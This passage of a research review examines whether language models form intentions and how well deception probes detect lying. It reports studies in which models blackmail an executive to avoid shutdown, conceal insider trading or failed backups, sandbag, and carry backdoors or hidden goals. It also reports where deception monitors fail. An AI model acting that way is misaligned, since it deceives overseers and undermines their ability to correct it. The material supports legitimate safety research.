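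The paper's abstract, on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page, calls the overall result "mixed". "Artificial Artists and their Intentions", a paper by Williams and five colleagues listed on the same page, is more favourable. It concludes that three kinds of intention that philosophers have thought necessary for making art may all arise in at least some generative models.

### Could "habit" be a fallback plan?

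Friedman and Duede question whether active rivals count against commitment. They point out that people who plan well keep a Plan B in mind and often carry out Plan A in a way that leaves Plan B open. The woman going to Leeds might firmly intend to catch one train but pay extra for a ticket that is also valid on a later one, so the later train affects what she does. Similarly, "rabbit" might be the model's plan and "habit" its fallback.

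The comparison shows that an agent can be committed to one option while another influences its behaviour. But the woman will take the later train only if something goes wrong with the earlier one, whereas a model that samples its words may end the line with "habit" even when nothing has made "rabbit" unsuitable.

When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote towards "habit", as it would if "habit" were a fallback. But the same thing would happen if the two words were simply competing, because removing the stronger one would let the weaker one win. A better test would be to change the text halfway through the line so that "rabbit" no longer made sense, and see whether the model switched to "habit". The researchers would also need to check that "habit" rarely won when "rabbit" still fitted. Williams allows for another possibility, that further research will find a separate state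 that settles the choice. Friedman and Duede don't insist that Claude has a fallback plan. They use the example to argue that researchers should start from behaviour in varied settings rather than from internal states examined in isolation.

### A model in a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined behaviour and internal states together in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, grids written as text, with one token for each square. The model had to reach a goal square by moving up, down, left or right, one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes.

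Judging by its behaviour, the model seemed to be pursuing the goal. On the smallest grids, 97.3 per cent of its moves were the best available, and on the largest, 78.7 per cent were. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run, as it would if it were planning a means to an end. However, when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards it. Someone who intended only to reach the goal would have had no use for the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

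The researchers then trained a probe to predict what was in a square of the grid, given the square's coordinates and a model activation from the end of the prompt. Repeating this for every square produced a map that was correct for roughly 70 per cent of squares. The map was inaccurate for walls, but even on the largest grids it placed the agent and the goal, on average, less than two steps from their true positions.

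Next, the researchers compared the model's moves with the best moves on the decoded map. The two matched 82.5 per cent of the time. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the decoded one. Some of the model's apparent failures to pursue its goal may therefore have been sensible moves based on an inaccurate representation of the grid. This would be hard to detect from behaviour alone, because an agent that is confused about where the goal is can move just like one that isn't trying to reach it.

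Some of the matches will be luck, because there are only four possible moves and often two of them are equally good. The real grid predicted the model's moves slightly better than the decoded map did, at about 87 per cent on average. The researchers think this is because they reduced each blurred position to a single square.

Another decoder predicted the model's next ten moves at once. Using activations from before the model wrote its chain of thought, it got the first five moves right in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing. Activations from after the chain of thought were better for predicting the next move (66.5 per cent, up from 41.5) but worse for predicting sequences of five or more. The map was also harder to decode from these later activations. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations away from the layout of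 the grid and towards the choice of the next move.

The study doesn't show that the model uses the map at the place where the probe finds it. Patching a single layer at the tokens the probe had read did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers patched every layer at once, and only at the grid tokens or the token just before the move. The decoded map may be like the rhyme at Llama's line break, which a probe can find although the model doesn't use it there.

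### Representing a goal and having one

Even a goal that affects a model's output may not be the model's own. A model that continues a crime story can represent what the burglar wants, because that helps it predict what the burglar will do. Goldstein and Levinstein also point out that nearly every theory explains beliefs and desires by some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act, so finding representations in a model doesn't settle whether it has beliefs and desires. They find the behaviour of language models in games suggestive, but the evidence as a whole inconclusive.

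Keshet thinks models lack something more basic, because any purposes their outputs seem to express are derived from people rather than intrinsic to the model. Keshet also thinks a responsible agent must attribute its actions to itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* bears on this second requirement. It reports that some models can use their earlier "intentions" to tell their own outputs from words researchers have inserted into their replies. When researchers inserted an out-of-place word, Claude tended to describe it as an accident, but it was more likely to accept the word as deliberate if they had also planted the concept in its earlier activations. This suggests that the model can check an output against a prior state of its own, which is a small step towards attributing the output to itself. It also shows that a state planted by someone else can satisfy this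 check.

Bratman's account offers a more practical way to tell a character's goal from the model's own. The burglar's goal should matter only while the model is writing the story, and should not affect which tools the model uses or which requests it refuses afterwards. A goal of the model's own would keep shaping its choices after the prompt stopped mentioning it, rule out conflicting tasks, and lead the model to look for new means if the old ones failed. Neither experiment could show whether a goal would last in this way, because the couplet was over within a line and in the maze the goal was in front of the model at every step.

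## What if the model has not settled on an intention?

A woman who hasn't told her friends where she is going for dinner may have booked a table and kept it secret, or she may not have thought about dinner yet. She may also be walking towards the restaurants, partly for the walk and partly because she is getting hungry. In that case, there may be no fact about whether she is going to dinner or just out for a walk.

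If a model has an intention that nobody can detect, researchers need better tools. If the intention has not formed yet, even perfect tools would find nothing now, but they might find it later. If there is no fact about which intention the model has, any tool that reports one is wrong.

### Twenty questions

In the game of twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) used the game to show how the chatbots of the time differed from people. A chatbot would answer consistently and, when the guesser gave up, name an object that fitted all its answers. But if the guesser regenerated that last reply, the chatbot would sometimes name a different object that also fitted, whereas a person who had thought of an object at the start would name the same one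 every time.

Shanahan and colleagues concluded that the chatbot had never chosen an object. They described all the objects that still fitted its answers as being "in superposition", meaning a set of possibilities that shrinks with each answer. They also pointed out that this is easy to fix by letting the model write its choice down where the guesser can't see it.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested this on two newer open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The models received ten numbered options and an instruction to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". At that point every run contained the same text and therefore the same activations, so any choice they held would have been the same in every run. When later asked for the secret choice, the models gave answers that ranged over all ten options. When the text instead stated that the secret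 choice was number 8, the models gave that option about 99.9 per cent of the probability. So the models could keep a secret choice, but they did not make one when told to.

A model might still have a favourite that it would name in every run. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for such a favourite by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the random draw. After each turn of a guessing game, they copied the conversation and asked the copy which target it had selected. GPT-4o's answer changed on 43 per cent of turns when the targets were numbers, and on 23 per cent when they were other things. The model had no stable choice on either of two interpretations of this result. Luo and colleagues interpret it as a drift in the model's internal beliefs, while Shkolnikov objects that the question itself changes the model's state, so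 the answers reveal only what the model favours once asked.

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) also proves that a chatbot that sees only the public conversation, with no private memory, can't host such games properly. Suppose a game of Hangman has reached "_ _ z z", and both "jazz" and "fuzz" fit the guesses so far. The player now guesses J. The right reply is yes if the secret is "jazz" and no if it is "fuzz", but the model sees the same text in both cases, so it must have the same probability of saying yes and can't be reliably right in both. The proof doesn't rule out a model whose weights would lead it to "jazz" after every such opening, but the answers in Shkolnikov's test were too varied for that.

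Baldelli and colleagues then tested four open models in 50 games each. After four turns, the researchers split each game into branches, asked for the secret word in one, and asked about a different candidate in each of the others. A model passed if it confirmed its own word and rejected the rest. With only the public conversation, the models passed in 2 to 12 per cent of games. Ordinary chat services discard a model's private reasoning between turns, but when the software kept it, the models passed in 82 to 98 per cent. A short private note that the model rewrote each turn worked about as well, with a pass rate of 76 to 100 per cent. A model with such a note literally has a hidden choice, which anyone who opened the note could read.

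A chatbot that has not settled on an intention may still say that it has. In a small case study, *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026), ChatGPT said it had picked a secret number in all five games. When the player later asked for the number, ChatGPT made one up in four games and said it had forgotten in the fifth.

### Where does an outcome become fixed?

Resampling can also show when a model's answer to an ordinary question becomes settled. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, took one complete answer from GPT-3.5 and went back to each token in it. They tried every alternative token with a probability of at least 5 per cent, and generated 30 continuations from each. The chance of a given final answer at any point is then:

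chance of the answer = Σ (probability of token w × chance of the answer after w), over the possible next tokens w

In one physics problem, GPT-3.5 had written an equation that gives the correct answer, 8.9. The next digit had a 54 per cent chance of being "9" and a 29 per cent chance of being "8". The model drew "9" and wrote 9.8, and from then on the wrong answer was almost certain. In a problem about an electricity bill, the most likely answer was $3,528 if the next token was an opening bracket but $504 if it was "by", though nobody would call writing a bracket a decision. Sudden shifts like these appeared in 63 per cent of the problems that involved joining the last letters of names, but in none of the problems about coin flips. Where there was no shift, the model usually favoured one answer throughout.

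Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, resampled whole sentences from the chains of thought of four reasoning models. In their main scenario, a model facing shutdown can blackmail an executive. If they removed a sentence and the model soon wrote something similar, they removed that too, and counted the removals needed before the model stopped expressing the idea. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after one to four removals, and removing them made almost no difference to whether the model blackmailed the executive. Sentences that laid out a plan took more removals to eliminate and had a larger effect on whether it did.

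The plan kept returning, so the model may have had an intention that resisted reconsideration. It may also have formed the same plan anew each time, because the prompt still contained the threat and the compromising information.

There may also be no moment when an outcome becomes fixed. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model a misleading hint about a multiple-choice question, such as that a professor favoured answer B. They chose 40 chains of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and copied longer and longer portions of each into a prompt with no hint. The probability of the hinted answer usually rose gradually rather than jumping at a single sentence.

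### Can a probe read the answer before the reasoning?

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) report in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* that a model's answer can be read from its activations before it starts to reason. They trained probes on activations from the last token before the chain of thought, in five small models and on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Every model's probe scored at least 0.98 on spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour. Scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where written reasoning helped most.

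Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, did the same for the decision to call a tool. Before the first reasoning token, their probes scored above 0.9 for both models on both sets of tasks. Accuracy dipped early in the reasoning and recovered by the end, and the early and late predictions agreed over 80 per cent of the time. Steering along the direction they had found could change the decision. One model, told to play a song with only a volume control available, originally explained that it couldn't. After steering, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

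Scores close to 1 do show that the outcome was nearly fixed in advance, because no probe could predict so well if many of the answers were still open. But all reruns of a prompt have the same activations before the reasoning starts, so the probe gives each of them the same reading. It distinguishes one question from another, and it may be detecting a fact about the question, such as whether a suitable tool is available. Cox and colleagues doubt that models have a feature for a "pre-committed answer". They think the probes pick up general concepts such as "implausible", which are enough to indicate the answer in context.

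A probe can also predict an answer that the model has not committed to. When Cox and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning with misleading reasoning, every model changed its answer on more than half of the anachronism questions, although the probes had predicted the original answers almost perfectly. A person who had already decided would probably change her answer less often.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) point out a further problem in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*: a probe may be reading the word the model is about to write. Using puzzles with several candidate answers, they probed Qwen3.5-4B at the token just before it mentioned a wrong candidate. A probe could identify that candidate 97 per cent of the time, but the final answer only 22 per cent of the time, close to the 19 per cent expected by chance. The final answer became easy to read only just before the model wrote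 it. On a different task, with a different model and type of probe, the final answer was easier to read than the candidate about to be mentioned, so this confusion doesn't explain every result.

When a model settles on an intention seems to depend on the task. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports that decisions about whether to act became readable only late in the reasoning. The simplest explanation is that models answer some questions almost immediately and work others out as they write, so they don't always decide first or always reason first.

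### Sixty disclosures and forty concealments

Suppose an agent is writing a weekly report for its manager, and a backup failed that week. Researchers stop the agent just before the paragraph on backups and have it continue the report 100 times from there. It mentions the failure in 60 continuations and conceals it in 40. A probe for concealment, applied to the activations at the stopping point, gives 0.4.

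The 0.4 could reflect doubt about something already settled, like a doctor's estimate that a patient has a 40 per cent chance of having a disease. Or it could correctly describe something still open, like the 0.5 probability that a coin nobody has tossed will land heads. The 100 continuations favour the second reading. They all began from the same activations, and if those had included a settled intention to conceal the failure, and the model could reliably carry it out, nearly all the continuations would have left the failure out.

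Without the reruns, nobody could tell. Imagine 100 stopping points, each from a different report, and a probe that gives 0.4 at every one.

| | Outcome settled at each point | Outcome open at each point |
|---|---|---|
| 100 reruns from every point | 40 points always lead to concealment, 60 never do | Every point leads to concealment in about 40 reruns |
| One run from every point | 40 concealments | About 40 concealments |
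| What 0.4 expresses | The observer's doubt | The chance of concealment |

Researchers often train and test probes on one run per prompt, which gives them only the second row. The same point can be put in terms of variance, a measure of spread. For an outcome that happens 40 per cent of the time, the variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and it divides into two parts:

0.24 = variance between points + average variance within points

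All the variance is between points if every outcome is settled, and within points if every outcome is equally open. Real cases could be a mixture, and only reruns would show how much of the variance is of each kind.

Whether 0.4 is correct also depends on the sampling settings. If concealment depended only on which of two candidate tokens the agent sampled at a single position, the agent would always disclose at temperature zero, but a probe applied at the stopping point would still give 0.4.

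Shkolnikov would say that the agent preferred to disclose, because a model's preference lies in how it ranks the options, not in which one the software draws. This works well for one-word answers, where both of Shkolnikov's models sometimes gave a false answer that they had ranked below the true one. It is less convincing for the report, because concealing a failed backup may take a whole paragraph of careful wording, which a single unlucky draw would not produce.

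Vera (2026), in *Intention Collapse*, proposes measuring how "decided" a model is by the entropy of its next-token probabilities. Entropy is zero when one option is certain and higher when the options are more evenly balanced. Applied to the two outcomes of the report, it gives:

−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.97 bits

An even split would give 1 bit. The next token can be almost certain even when the outcome is still very uncertain, as when the agent is about to write the heading "Backups". In a small experiment on maths problems, Vera found that this measure was much lower when the model reasoned first, but that it was a poor predictor of which individual problems the model would get right. Vera also defines the model's intention as its whole internal state before it writes. On that definition a model always has an intention, so the definition can't identify a model that hasn't formed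 one.

An agent may have an intention even when the outcome is open. It might intend to report the failure only if the paragraph has room, and there might be room in only 60 of the continuations. Or it might intend to report the failure but do so unreliably, as a batter intends to hit the ball but often misses. Researchers would need to find out how the 60 continuations differ from the other 40.

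### How people leave things open

People are often undecided too. The philosopher Richard Holton argued in 2008 that someone can have a partial intention, which is an intention to do something as one of several alternative ways of reaching the same goal. A woman who must get to the airport might book a taxi and also ask a neighbour to stand by. She partially intends to take the taxi and partially intends to go with the neighbour, and is already preparing for both. Having a partial intention to take the taxi is different from being 60 per cent likely to take it, so the split of 60 to 40 is not evidence that the agent has a partial intention. If the agent's report had promised an appendix on technical problems, that would be some evidence, because the failure could go there if the main text left it out.

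A person can also change her mind, usually because she has noticed or reconsidered something, but GPT-3.5's answer to the physics problem changed because of which digit came up. Bigelow and colleagues give the example of a person who means to begin a story about a man waking up in a hotel but accidentally says "hole". She would correct herself, whereas a model might go on to write a story about a hole. They suggest that people usually have some plan before they speak, while models decide as they go, though people improvising a story may be more like models. Claude's rhymes are evidence that later models sometimes plan ahead, at least within a line.

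People sometimes do things intentionally without having intended to beforehand. In an example from the philosopher John Searle, a man thinking about a problem gets up and starts pacing the room on purpose, though he never planned to. So even if the agent had no intention at the stopping point, it could form one as it writes, and its concealment in a particular continuation need not be an accident.

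One of Shkolnikov's results suggests how this might happen. Once a model had picked an option by random sampling and the choice was part of the text, the model kept to it in about 99 per cent of later branches. A probe might therefore give 0.4 at the stopping point and 0.95 two sentences later, and both readings could be correct. The agent's own account would be less useful, because Shkolnikov found that models' explanations matched whichever option the sampling had picked. A statement such as "I had decided to leave it out" would therefore be poor evidence of an earlier decision.

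### Whose intention is it?

So far, this report has used "the model" for three possible agents: the network, whose weights are the same in every conversation; a single conversation, with its own text and activations; and the character the network is playing, such as a helpful assistant or a burglar in a story.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) shows that a network can lack a consistent set of beliefs even though many of the documents it writes express one. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 short documents by imaginary authors. A third of the authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and a third believed both sets, even where they conflicted. The trained network wrote documents of each kind in roughly the same proportions. After five tokens, a probe could identify the kind of author with 98 per cent accuracy. Andreas adds that a language model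 doesn't start out committed to any particular author, because information about the author enters gradually as the model draws each token.

If the agent is the network, a tendency to conceal failed backups in 40 per cent of reports could be a lasting fact about it. But that tendency is not an intention to conceal them, just as a town's burglary rate is not an intention to burgle.

Shanahan and colleagues say that the network has no goals and that only its characters appear to have them. They think a chatbot maintains a range of possible characters rather than playing a fixed one. They were mainly describing networks that had not yet had the further training that gives commercial assistants their personality. That training probably narrows the range.

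A chatbot's character can have an intention that nothing in the network determined at the time. If a novelist decides in chapter 20 that the butler is the murderer, then in the story he was already planning the murder in chapter 1, even though nothing in her head determined this when she wrote that chapter. Similarly, a chatbot that ends the game with "zebra" has been playing a character who had a zebra in mind all along. A probe could not find the zebra in the activations from the first turn because it was not there.

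Shkolnikov tried to separate a character's goal from the model's own. The models played Alpha, a trading system that had used inside information and now had to report to its manager. The prompt explained that Alpha's profits were fictional and that the model's own performance had a separate score. In exploratory tests, Alpha's profits and the model's score both affected how strongly the models favoured concealment. The score shifted the preference by about 6 percentage points in Gemma and 11 in Qwen, and the profits shifted it by about 1 and 3. In another test, telling Alpha to maximise returns made concealment more likely even when concealment would lose money. Neither goal fully explains the models' preferences, which also makes it hard to label such examples when training a deception probe.

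A single conversation is usually the most useful candidate for the manager reading the report, since one conversation produced it. Researchers can also resample from successive points in that conversation to see when concealment became likely. This gets harder if the agent works for days and passes written notes from one conversation to the next. An instruction in those notes to keep quiet about the backup could then guide conversations after the one in which it was written.

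## Can a probe tell a lie from role-play, a reflex or a mistaken belief?

Whether someone has lied depends partly on what they believed. Suppose an agent reports that last night's backup succeeded when it failed. The agent lied if it believed the backup had failed, but it was only wrong if it had misread the log. In everyday usage, lying usually also requires an intent to deceive, although many AI researchers leave this out of their definitions. The report could be worded the same way in every case, so researchers have looked for the difference in the model's activations.

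### How a deception probe works

One of the best-known deception probes comes from a 2025 paper by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, describe how it works. The researchers put simple facts after an instruction to be honest and again after an instruction to be deceptive, cutting off the end of each fact. They then trained a linear probe to tell the two sets of activations apart. To score a response of n tokens, they average the probe's output:

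score = (1/n) Σₜ σ(w · hₜ + b)

Here hₜ is the activation at token t, w and b are the numbers the probe has learned, and σ converts each result to a value between 0 and 1. Finally, they set the threshold so that only 1 per cent of ordinary, harmless responses exceed it.

The Apollo researchers worked with Llama 3.3 70B. Besides role-play scenarios, they tested whether the probe could detect a model concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on safety tests, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026). They reported that the probe caught 96 per cent of deceptive responses to the role-play scenarios, with 1 per cent false alarms. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found that the released code had set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of whole responses. After they corrected this,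 the probe caught 73.2 per cent.

Even a 1 per cent false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections if deception is rare. If 1 response in 1,000 were deceptive, 100,000 responses would include 100 deceptive ones. The probe would catch 96 of them at the reported rate, or about 73 at the corrected rate, and would also flag about 999 honest responses.

### Who decides which examples are lies?

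These percentages are reliable only if the test responses were correctly labelled as deceptive or honest. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that nobody yet has good enough labels. (Bilal Chughtai also worked on the Apollo probe.) They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. To label a response as strategic deception, researchers must already know what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve, which is what they want to use the detector to find out.

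Some deception involves no strategy. A stick insect deceives predators by looking like a stick. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then run out to play, having learned only that whining gets the door opened. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent think. The dog's owner could test whether it is doing the same by acting sceptical and seeing whether it gives up. If it keeps whining, it is probably acting out of habit. Smith and colleagues think the same is probably true of a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice.

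Their example of a loan-application model is harder. One copy of the model summarised applications, and another decided on them using only the summaries. Training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically. It may have been planning to get the information past the monitor, or it may have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues would guess it was a habit, because the task is so narrow, but they say that only further experiments could show which it was. One experiment might be to tell the model that the monitor had been switched off. The model might then mention nationality openly if it had been hiding it on purpose, but would probably keep writing the same way if it was only following a habit.

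Role-play causes a different difficulty, because a model may say something false as part of a story. In one scenario from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House. The President asks whether the documents are secure after a breach that only the agent knows about. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, which MASK would count as dishonest. But Gemini also described the agent snapping to attention with adrenaline in his veins, as if it were writing fiction. A novelist doesn't lie to readers by writing a character who lies. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to write prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, though the question itself may have made the prompts seem more artificial.

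The insider-trading test has a similar weakness, because its prompt tells the model to play the trading system Alpha. In another test, the user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the correct answer will help build a bioweapon, and demands a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan. A model trying to fool the user would be unlikely to add that explanation. Smith and colleagues suspect that Gemma was trying to compromise between refusing and obeying, although it may also have been trying to deceive the user, but badly.

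A prompt can also change what a model believes. Suppose researchers tell Gemini that it is Qwen, another company's model, and label "I am Qwen" as a lie because Gemini normally gives its own name. Smith and colleagues followed such prompts with "You can stop roleplaying now." After a MASK scenario, this almost always made Gemini identify itself correctly. It also worked after the instruction "Pretend you are Qwen". But if the prompt had simply stated that Gemini was Qwen, Gemini usually kept saying so. They conclude that the plain statement had changed its belief, which would make "I am Qwen" a mistake and not a lie. The contrast between the two prompts supports this, though Gemini may also follow a plain statement in its instructions more persistently than a request to pretend.

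### Why are a model's beliefs and aims hard to work out?

Smith and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in holding that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps to predict what the system does. If we know two of what an agent believes, wants and does, we can often work out the third. For example, because we know that dogs want food, we can infer that a hungry dog walking past an unguarded sausage probably hasn't noticed it. Researchers have no such starting point for a language model, so many combinations of beliefs and aims could explain the same output. A model's beliefs also change with its context much more easily than an animal's do.

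A chatbot's beliefs are harder to identify because all it does is talk. If a man says his car won't start and then drives off in it, his action shows that he didn't believe what he said. If a chatbot contradicts itself, neither statement is better evidence than the other of what it really believes. Agents can act on their beliefs by using tools, so they offer more evidence.

Even with perfect labels, a probe might have nothing to detect. A chess program may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, without any internal state that represents "discovered attack". Its search through possible moves can produce each one separately. If deception in models were like this, we would have no reason to expect a probe that had learned to recognise some cases to recognise the next. However, Smith and colleagues think simple forms of deception probably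 do have mechanisms of their own.

### Ways around the labelling problem

In Liars' Bench, a dataset that Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, a statement counts as a lie if the model believed it to be false, regardless of intent. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception. A detector for them could still help to uncover a hidden plan, because an overseer could question the model about the plan and check the answers. But researchers still have to establish what the model believed, so reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs remain a problem, as do labelling errors. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the bioweapon-style questions in Liars' Bench. It disagreed with the answer key for 34 per cent of the responses labelled as lies, so some of those responses may have been correct.

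A lie detector will also miss deception that uses no lies. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. For example, an agent hiding a failed backup could truthfully write that the backup started on time.

Researchers could take their labels from the chain of thought instead. If a model writes there that it plans to mislead someone, they can label the response deceptive with little doubt. But this method would label as honest any deception the model doesn't mention there, and a probe trained on these labels might detect only talk about deceiving.

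Another approach is to train a belief into a model, along with a tendency to deny it. Researchers then have to check that the model holds the belief. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models trained to hide something and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate how likely their own answers were to be true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Models that gave deceptive answers because a prompt had requested false ones rated them between 0.05 and 0.12 on average. The researchers also tested models with a backdoor, meaning that earlier training had taught them to answer falsely whenever the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. Two of these models gave their false answers average ratings of 0.84 and 0.87. A rating doesn't prove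 what a model believes, but these two models' answers look more like reflex or mistaken belief than lying.

Smith and colleagues also consider studying deception that nobody has staged, but such cases often have more possible explanations than staged ones. Another option they consider is simply hoping that detectors trained on easy cases will work on harder ones. The detectors may do so, but researchers would need labelled examples of strategic deception to know.

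Their most promising suggestion is a game such as Werewolf, in which some players have to lie to win. If the detector works, a player who has it should win more than half the time against an equally good player who doesn't. This test doesn't require anyone to decide whether a particular statement was a lie. But the detector might succeed by recognising who has the werewolf's role, so researchers would have to try it on several games.

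### What do truth probes pick up?

Some researchers train probes on statements that are plainly true or false, so that nobody has to judge intent. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two such methods and found that they failed to generalise "in very basic ways". For example, a probe that correctly classified sentences like "Paris is in France" could misclassify negated ones like "Paris is not in France".

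Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, set out to fix this. They found that separating true statements from false ones takes two directions in the activations, not one. A simplified version shows why a probe might fail. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose one direction records t and the other records t × p. A probe that gives these directions weights a and b produces:

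score = at + btp = t(a + bp)

A truth probe can draw on two directions in a model's activations. The first separates true from false statements in the same way whether or not they are negated, while the second reverses under negation. Both work on affirmative statements, so training on those alone can't show which direction matters. If the second contributes more to the probe's score, the probe calls true negated statements false. Training on both kinds of statement encourages the probe to rely on the first direction. *Truth is Universal* reports 94 per cent accuracy on simple statements and 95 per cent on more complex lies.

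That repair dealt with negation but left other misleading patterns. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing probes on models playing 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if it matched the character's beliefs. They did so because a false answer can mislead a user whatever caused it.

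Most of the probes did well when the true answers followed an ordinary assistant prompt and the false ones followed a character prompt, but a probe could do this by recognising the prompt. So the researchers put both answers after the character prompt. In another test, they asked the model to put the answer to a sum in square brackets, then gave the probes a wrong answer in square brackets and a correct one in round brackets. The table shows how often each probe ranked a true answer more truthful than a false one, where 0.5 is chance. All the results are for Llama 3.3 70B.

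| What researchers trained the probe on | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Brackets test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions (Apollo) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" (Cooney and colleagues) | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false statements, including negated ones | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| The same, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly (von Klinski and colleagues) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

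The first three probes seem to have partly learned whether an answer follows instructions. Honest answers usually do, so this works except when an answer is honest but doesn't follow instructions, or the reverse. The new probe's perfect score on the brackets test is unsurprising, because its training data separated truth from obedience. Its score with the character prompts is better evidence, since its training data included no characters. Von Klinski and colleagues expect that other misleading patterns remain.

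### Lies that nobody asked for

Probes tend to do best on lies that researchers have requested. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a detector that scored between 0.90 and 1.00 when a prompt asked for deception, but between 0.53 and 0.72 on deception that nobody had requested.

Cooney and colleagues built 13 models with hidden beliefs and trained them to deny those beliefs. One model believed that its user was female. It said it had no information about the user's gender, but when translating "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form of the verb. The researchers scored each detector by averaging the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it cleared. The Apollo probe's score fell from 0.85 on requested lies to 0.52 on these models, and the researchers' own "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A model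 that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only examples in which the belief was visible there. They acknowledge that they can test probes only on lies that are detectable by other means, because confirming that a model is lying already requires some way of detecting the belief.

Later probes did much better on some of these models. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 152,980 transcripts labelled for whether the model had said something it believed to be false. Nearly all the transcripts contained the evidence for their label, such as a tool result that the model later contradicted. The researchers then tested the probes on denials that no reader could judge from the text. Two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one had it. With the chain of thought removed, a probe ranked a lie above an honest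 denial 99.5 per cent of the time.

This is strong evidence that activations can distinguish a lie from an honest statement in the same words. Across eight models with hidden goals, the probe's median score was 90.8 per cent. But comparing the probabilities that each model gave to admitting and denying a lie worked about as well without a probe, scoring 91.3 per cent.

In two cases the probe's results didn't match the labels, and Hollinsworth and colleagues give reasons to think the probe was right. They had trained one model to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, but to behave normally with free users. The probe flagged 94 per cent of its denials to business customers but only 2 per cent of those to free users. They suggest that the character the model plays for free users "believes" it has no hidden goal. The other model was meant to secretly underperform at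 maths, and the probe scored only 63 per cent on its denials. The score rose to 93 per cent when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour, so the model may not have had the goal in mind before. This explanation is plausible, but if an auditor explained every miss this way, no result could count against the probe.

### What would a perfect score establish?

If a probe agreed with every label in a large test, that would show that the responses labelled as lies have different activations from the others, and that the probe can detect the difference. What the difference means would depend on how researchers had chosen the labels. A perfect probe would flag a model playing a flat-earther under the rule that von Klinski and colleagues use, but not under a rule that doesn't count role-play as lying. Activations can't settle which rule is right, because the rules differ over what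 to call a lie, not over what happened in the model.

If some of a test's labels are wrong, a probe that matched all of them would have learned to detect something other than lying. Cooney and colleagues similarly note that a perfect lie detector might score below 100 per cent on their own tests.

Even a perfect score would not show that the state the probe reads helps produce the lie. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that being able to detect deception does not always mean being able to control it. Asad and colleagues found that probes could recover whether one of their models had been deceptive, but found no evidence that this signal was active while the model was writing its answer.

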